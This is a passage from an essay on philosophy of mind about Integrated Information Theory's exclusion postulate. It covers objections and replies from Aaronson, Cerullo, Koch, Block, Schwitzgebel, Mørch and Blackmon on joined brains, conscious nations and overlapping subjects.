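It is also unclear what it means for a grid to have "more" consciousness than a person. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises this question and rejects several answers. Presumably nobody means that the grid has ten times as many experiences, or that it experiences sounds as ten times louder.

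Version 4.0 defines the phrase more precisely, because Φ adds up the distinctions and relations within an experience. Tononi and Boly hold that even an experience of pure darkness and silence must contain an immense number of these. On that reading, a huge grid would experience something like a huge blank expanse, with a great many locations and relations between them. This makes the claim less absurd, but it also makes Φ a poor guide to what people usually value in a mind. One commenter, Sid K, asked whether Tononi would rather see someone destroy a grid of XOR gates or a living human cerebellum. Another, Will, answered that a subject that could experience only empty space could not suffer, so one could accept that it has experience without owing it much moral concern.

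### Cerullo's rival theory

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, uses Aaronson's examples to argue that integrated information is not sufficient for consciousness. He also attacks the reasoning that led Tononi to integrated information, which he calls the principle of "information exclusion". This principle holds that an experience is more conscious the more alternatives it rules out, and it is different from the exclusion postulate.

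Tononi illustrated the idea with a photodiode and a person who both face a dark room. The photodiode rules out only light, while the person also rules out everything else they could have seen, such as blue elephants running around the room. Cerullo does not share the intuition that ruling things out generates experience. He accepts that brains distinguish a great many states, but thinks this follows from their function of representing information and reveals little about consciousness.

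Cerullo made up a competitor to IIT, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, to test how much the evidence from neuroscience supports IIT. The competitor claims that consciousness is information travelling in loops. Its measure, Omicron, is the amount of circulation in the whole system minus the amount left after the minimal partition. On this theory, a photodiode isn't conscious because it has no loops. The cerebellum has little circulation because its modules are separate. Cutting the corpus callosum leaves two systems, each with plenty of loops. Cerullo concludes that his deliberately trivial theory explains these cases as well as IIT does.

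The example is effective against the claim that evidence from the cerebellum and split brains favors Φ over other measures. It is less effective against integration in general, because Omicron also measures integration, by comparing the whole with its parts across a minimal cut. Cerullo also explains the cerebellum by the same lack of sideways connections that Tononi cites. Other evidence might still distinguish the two theories. There would seem to be more reason to include the long loops through the basal ganglia under a theory that measures circulation than under IIT. However, Cerullo does not define Omicron precisely enough to check this.

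Cerullo thinks Aaronson and Tononi disagree about the grid because they mean different things by "consciousness". Aaronson means the kind that accompanies awareness, memory and planning in animals, which Cerullo calls cognitive consciousness. Cerullo thinks IIT measures at most a noncognitive "protoconsciousness" that a grid could have without any mind. On this view, Tononi could be right that the grid has experience and Aaronson could also be right that it isn't conscious. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, commenting on Aaronson's post, similarly suggested that a good theory should require some processes in a system to monitor others.

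IIT's proponents would not accept this settlement, because they claim that the same kind of structure accounts for both a person's experience and a grid's. But Cerullo also has a practical worry that does not depend on the labels. If doctors found a high Φ in an unresponsive patient, that single value would not tell them whether the patient was in pain, dreaming or having a blank experience like the grid's. IIT's proponents could reply that the patient's cause-effect structure would show which, but nobody can work out that structure for a human brain.

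## Connected brains, crowds and nations

An isolated grid of gates is not part of any larger integrated system, so under the exclusion postulate it need only be compared with smaller sets of its own gates. People, however, belong to couples, crowds and nations, all of which overlap with their members. Under IIT, whether those people are subjects depends partly on how integrated the groups are.

### Joining two brains

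Suppose Anna and Ben are talking. What each says changes the other's brain, so together they have some integration. But their neurons affect each other only by way of a throat, the air and an ear. Even if those steps count as part of the system, a cut between the two people severs far fewer links than a cut through the middle of either cortex. Severing one link loses at most 1 ibit, so if the cut between them is the minimum partition, the pair's φs cannot exceed the number of links it severs. The pair therefore presumably has a much lower φs than either brain, and the conversation has two subjects, not three. *Consciousness* likewise lists "a group of individuals" alongside heaps of sand as something that is not conscious.

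Koch has often described what would happen if artificial links directly connected two brains. In a 2020 piece on his website, he calls this "brain bridging" and imagines that both legal and illegal versions have become popular. At first, each person would simply gain new experiences. In a conversation that Mind Matters (2025) transcribed, he compares this stage to virtual reality and says he would still be Christof but would also see what the other person saw.

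In a talk quoted on organism.earth, Koch says the next stage begins when the two brains together have more integrated information than either has alone. He expects the change to be abrupt. GeekWire quotes his prediction that both people's experience would vanish and that "our death coincides with the birth of a new amalgamated über-mind". The new subject would have four cortical hemispheres, two mouths and four arms.

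The values in this table are invented, and for simplicity the links leave each person's own φs unchanged.

| Connection | φs of Anna's complex | φs of Ben's complex | φs of the two together | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speech only | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | Anna and Ben |
| some links | 10 | 8 | 5 | Anna and Ben |
| many links | 10 | 8 | 9 | Anna and Ben |
| more links | 10 | 8 | 9.9 | Anna and Ben |
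| a few more | 10 | 8 | 10.1 | one joint subject |

In the third and fourth rows, Anna and Ben together have a higher φs than Ben alone. Ben remains a subject because Anna's complex has the highest φs of all and so rules out the joint system first. In the last row, the joint system has a higher φs than Anna too, so under the theory one subject replaces two, the reverse of what happens when a brain is split.

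Koch seems to go beyond the exclusion postulate when he calls this a death. In organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory*, he tells his interviewer, Hans, that both of them would be gone. The postulate does imply that neither brain would still have its own experience. But the complex in a single brain presumably also gains and loses neurons from moment to moment, and we don't normally call that dying. Whether Anna survives as part of something larger depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which the postulate does not settle.

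In the *Mind Matters* transcript, Michael Egnor objected to Koch that the experiment had already happened naturally, in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch (2025) reports in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap* that Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. If they are nevertheless two subjects, sharing a lot of information is not enough to merge two minds.

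IIT's proponents can accept this, because the twins may be like Anna and Ben in one of the middle rows. The twins would be a counterexample only if their brains together had a higher φs than either brain alone, and nobody can measure that.

### Earlier bans on conscious parts

In 1967, well before Tononi, the philosopher Hilary Putnam denied that one subject can contain another. He proposed that being in pain means being in a certain functional state, defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other states. He added the condition that nothing that can feel pain has parts that separately have the organization needed for pain. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, notes that Putnam wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject that feels pain. Putnam gave no further reason, and Blackmon suspects he thought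 it was obvious.

In 1978 Ned Block imagined the people of China each doing the work of one neuron and communicating to reproduce the organization of a brain. Functionalism then seems to imply that the nation has an experience as well as its citizens, which Block thought counted against functionalism. Putnam's clause against conscious parts would rule out the nation's experience, but Block considered the clause arbitrary. In his counterexample, tiny people in tiny spaceships imitate elementary particles, and these ships gradually replace the ordinary matter in your body. Block saw no reason why you should stop having experiences, although you would then have conscious parts.

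Unlike Putnam's ban, IIT's can exclude either the parts or the whole. In Block's nation, each citizen's brain is presumably far more integrated than the network of people, so the citizens are subjects and the nation is not. If simple devices replaced the citizens, the network might become a subject. In the tiny spaceships case, you would remain a subject only if your cortex had a higher φs than the pilots inside it, and then the pilots would have no experience of their own.

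Eric Schwitzgebel defends the claim in the title of his 2015 article, *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. The United States takes in information, pursues goals, defends itself and monitors its own condition. Schwitzgebel compares it with imaginary aliens, including a large, intelligent animal with millions of insects in its head instead of neurons. A materialist who would grant experience to such an animal because of its behavior and organization needs a reason to deny experience to the United States. His claim is conditional, so one can also avoid the conclusion by rejecting materialism.

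François Kammerer replied that a materialist can deny that the United States is conscious by adopting a narrower ban on nested consciousness than Putnam's. Under his principle, conscious parts prevent a whole from being conscious only if, roughly, the whole has the right organization solely because those parts represent that organization to themselves. A soldier obeys an order because he understands that it comes from his government, whereas an insect in the alien's head has no idea that the alien exists. The alien could therefore be conscious although the United States is not.

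Kammerer's ban has an advantage over exclusion because it never takes experience away from the members. But it is hard to see why a citizen's thoughts about the nation should prevent the nation from having an experience. IIT at least gives a general reason for denying the nation experience, which is that the nation has a lower φs than its citizens.

### A small rise in integration

Schwitzgebel (2012) also objects to exclusion itself, arguing in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts* that it only replaces one set of counterintuitive consequences with another. Exclusion conflicts with materialists' usual assumption that beings with similar behaviour, self-reports, functional sophistication and evolutionary history do not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

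Suppose that a nation's φs is slightly below that of each of its citizens, and a few new communication links raise it slightly above. According to IIT, every citizen who belongs to the larger complex would stop having an experience of their own, yet they could all go on working, talking and complaining about their headaches as before.

The objection concerns what the theory implies, so it doesn't depend on whether any nation is likely to qualify as a single subject. To qualify, a nation would need a higher φs than the brains of its citizens, even when cut where it is easiest to divide. Every nation may well fall far short of this, because people exchange very little information compared with the neurons in one cortex.

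*Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (Mørch 2019) describes ten brains wired together as a grid. The grid has a much lower Φ, the measure used at the time to choose between systems, than any of the brains. But under IIT the Φ of a suitable grid rises with its size, so adding brains without strengthening the links would eventually give the grid a higher Φ than any of the brains, perhaps at the trillionth brain. Every brain in the grid would then stop being a separate subject, including those so far from the last connection that it has no effect on them.

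Tononi told Mørch that with any noise in the connections, adding more brains eventually stops raising Φ. The networks of XOR gates in the previous section show the same limit. Mørch answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that a real grid might have higher Φ than conscious units that were less integrated than human brains.

IIT's proponents can also accept the consequence, since they already deny that behaviour shows whether a system is conscious. But this case is harder to accept than that of a silicon brain or a computer simulation, because those differ in physical structure from the brain they imitate, while most of the brains in Mørch's grid do not change at all.

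### Whether experience depends on outside things

Mørch's main objection is that exclusion makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings. A property is intrinsic if having it does not depend on what other things are like. A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because someone taller can walk in. Having the highest φs is more like being the tallest. When the last few links in the table raise the joint φs from 9.9 to 10.1, Anna stops being a separate subject even if those links change nothing in most of her brain. Removing the oxygen from a room would also end her experience, but only by changing her brain.

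Blackmon strengthens the objection by imagining a duplicate. Suppose the joint system has a higher φs than either brain alone, and someone makes an exact physical copy of Anna's brain. Simple devices follow a fixed script to send the copy the signals that Anna's brain receives from Ben's, at the right times. The copy does not belong to any system with a higher φs, so it is a subject, even though it is physically identical to Anna's brain, which is not a subject.

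A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. Philosophers usually claim only that zombies are conceivable, but Blackmon concludes that under exclusion they are physically possible. He also points out a surprising consequence of IIT. If the theory is true, someone who knows by introspection that they are conscious can infer that no larger system containing their complex has the highest φs.

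Mørch thinks exclusion only seems to contradict IIT's first axiom, which states that experience exists intrinsically. On Mørch's reading, the axiom means that an experience exists for itself, and something can exist for itself while also depending on other things. This removes the contradiction, but it is still hard to believe that being a subject depends on other systems, because a person who stops being the tallest in the room is otherwise the same, while a person who stops being a subject loses everything they experience.

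Other theories have a similar problem. Removing a single neuron from a global workspace usually leaves a system that is still a global workspace. Supporters of that theory must either accept many overlapping subjects or say that only the largest workspace counts, and being the largest is not an intrinsic property. Counting only the smallest workspace would avoid this objection, since that depends only on what is inside it, but a child's consciousness could then not grow as the workspace in its brain expanded, because the original small workspace would still be the subject.

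Mørch concludes that almost any plausible theory must give up one of these claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- Consciousness consists of more fundamental properties, such as physical ones.

IIT's proponents could give up the first claim and keep exclusion as it is. Mørch argues that dependence on remote things is then no worse than dependence on nearby ones. It seems worse only because we imagine a signal crossing the distance, but someone can stop being the tallest person without any signal reaching them. This option leaves the problem of ties. Mørch considered a rule that discards tied systems and chooses the next highest, as IIT 4.0 now does, and thought such rules might seem highly arbitrary.

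Giving up the second claim means dropping exclusion, but consciousness in IIT would still not be intrinsic, because φs itself depends on background conditions. Suppose A always copies B, while B copies A if a third unit, C, is on and is always off if C is off. C keeps whatever state it has. If A and B are both off, they stay off whether C is on or off. Yet by the 2023 formulas, the pair has a φs of 2 ibits if C is on and zero if C is off, so turning C off would end the pair's experience without changing anything that happens in the pair.

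One can give up the third claim by saying that the highest φs causes consciousness and is not identical to it. An intrinsic property can have an outside cause. But if physical events already have sufficient physical causes, an additional, non-physical experience seems to have no causal role. Mørch prefers the fusion view, on which the tiny experiences of particles blend into one larger experience and cease to exist separately. The larger experience then takes over their causal role.

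The fusion view requires an extra law of nature to determine when fusion happens, and there would be no physical sign of it. This may be less of a problem for IIT than for other theories, because its proponents already attribute some experience to very simple things.

Blackmon replies that fusion does not solve the problem, because Anna's brain and its copy would still be physically identical and only one would be conscious. Mørch could answer that they are identical only in what physics describes, while their inner natures differ. Consciousness would then be intrinsic on her definition. But the difference in inner nature would still come from a comparison with something outside Anna's brain, which was the troubling part of the original objection.

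### Letting subjects overlap

Blackmon would drop exclusion instead. He compares consciousness with mass and temperature, which a thing and its parts can have at the same time. Anna, Ben and the joint system could then all be subjects. An extra link would never end anyone's consciousness, and no tiny change would have to replace one subject with another.

Blackmon also thinks there is evidence for overlap in the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetize one hemisphere of a patient's brain and then the other to find out which one handles language and memory. One patient reported that while the left side was asleep, every word felt as if it were on the tip of their tongue. Blackmon argues that a part of the brain that was still working must have noticed the loss, and that it could do so only if it had already been conscious before the anaesthetic. If so, that part was already a subject inside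 a larger one.

IIT's proponents would say that the subject shrank to the working hemisphere and later expanded again. Blackmon objects that the hemisphere would then either have false memories of being conscious or remember what it was like to be a different subject. This seems too strong, because it would also apply to ordinary memory. If the complex gains or loses a few neurons between breakfast and lunch, a slightly different set of neurons remembers breakfast, but nobody concludes that the memory is false. Whatever lets a subject survive small changes might also let it survive larger ones. The patient's report therefore fits both accounts.

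Others find it absurd that subjects could overlap. Trenton Merricks argues that if people overlapped, a haircut would kill those who had the lost hair among their parts. Jonathan Simon argues that someone with more neurons would contain more overlapping minds and so have a higher moral status. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo reply that the number of experiences may be what matters morally, in which case a pain shared by two overlapping subjects would count only once.

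Roelofs has also developed a general account of overlapping subjects. As Mørch describes it in her 2025 paper, any set of experiences that are unified with one another forms a subject in a minimal sense. A person's visual experiences would form one such subject, and so would the same experiences without one small patch of colour. Most of these subjects would not be people, because they lack a coherent psychology. This makes the huge number of subjects less strange, but it also makes being a subject less significant.

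Mørch argues that a subject needs a second feature, that its experiences are not unified with any others. Suppose one subject has experiences A, B and C, and another has only A and B. The first can exist only if A and B are unified with C, and the second only if they are not, so it would be contradictory for subjects to overlap.

Mørch's argument assumes that a subject is just a unified set of experiences. If a subject is instead a separate thing that has experiences, two subjects could share some of them without contradiction. She considers such separate things unnecessary, and IIT's proponents would presumably agree, since Tononi and Boly write that an experience exists for itself, without a separate entity that has it.

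Roelofs would reject the second feature. Mørch answers that she cannot conceive of a unified, bounded set of experiences without a subject, but can easily conceive of her visual experiences not being a subject of their own. This is weak evidence, because someone who accepts Roelofs's definition would call those same visual experiences a subject.

Even if Mørch is right, her argument supports only part of the exclusion postulate. It rules out shared experiences, but two sets of neurons might overlap and each have an experience that is not part of the other's. Similarly, the Hogan twins might have two matching visual experiences rather than share one, and Mørch thinks they must. The argument also doesn't explain why the set with the highest φs should be the subject. Mørch suggests that other theories could use the largest workspace or the maximum of something else.

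Dropping the maximum also creates an empirical problem. Mørch points out in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* that a brain in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia still has some integrated information.

With exclusion, one can say that the main complex has broken up because its parts now have higher values than the whole. Without it, the whole sleeping brain would still be a subject, perhaps with a dim experience that nobody remembers. She finds that explanation somewhat ad hoc, and worrying if it is true of anaesthesia. The exclusion explanation is neater, but nobody has yet shown that the parts of a sleeping brain have higher values than the whole.

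### Experience as the inner nature of matter

The same paper examines whether IIT fits Russellian panpsychism. Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes how things relate to one another but not what they are like in themselves. Russellian panpsychists propose that experience is this inner nature. An electron's experience would then be the thing that has the electron's charge and mass, so experience would be part of the physical world without interfering with physical causes.

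These panpsychists lack a physical sign of when small experiences combine, and IIT could provide one. Philip Goff has suggested that a special relation binds experiences together and that it might be the inner nature of spatial relations. But everything in space stands in spatial relations, so every group of particles would be a subject. If the relation held only within complexes, there would be far fewer subjects.

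However, Mørch argues that IIT and Russellian panpsychism conflict as they stand. If the units of a human brain and a silicon copy behave identically at the grain of neurons, and φs is highest at that grain, IIT implies that both have the same experience. But carbon and silicon atoms behave differently, and according to Russellian panpsychism, a difference in behaviour under the same laws of nature requires a difference in experience. IIT leaves no such difference, because the two brains have the same experience and exclusion implies that atoms inside a complex have none of their own.

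Mørch offers two solutions. In the first, fine physical detail affects the qualities of an experience but not its structure. The person with the silicon brain would see tomatoes and grass in colours we cannot imagine, but the two colours would differ as much as red and green do for us. This preserves the exclusion postulate, but it conflicts with the claim that a complex's cause-effect structure accounts for everything about its experience. It is also unclear how physical detail could turn into a quality.

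The other solution is to apply exclusion separately at each grain. Subjects with units of the same size could not overlap, but a brain and its atoms could both have experiences if the brain had a higher φs at its own grain than at any finer one. However, a uniform patch of green in someone's experience might then consist of many tiny experiences that are not green. Many panpsychists could not easily accept this, because they hold that an experience is exactly as it seems.

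Exclusion by grain would also make a highly integrated nation less of a threat to its citizens' experience. A system with whole people as its units could be a subject, if its φs were high enough, without ending those people's experience, because the units of a person's complex are much smaller. Exclusion by grain would not protect Anna and Ben in this way, because their separate brains and their joint system all have neurons as their units.
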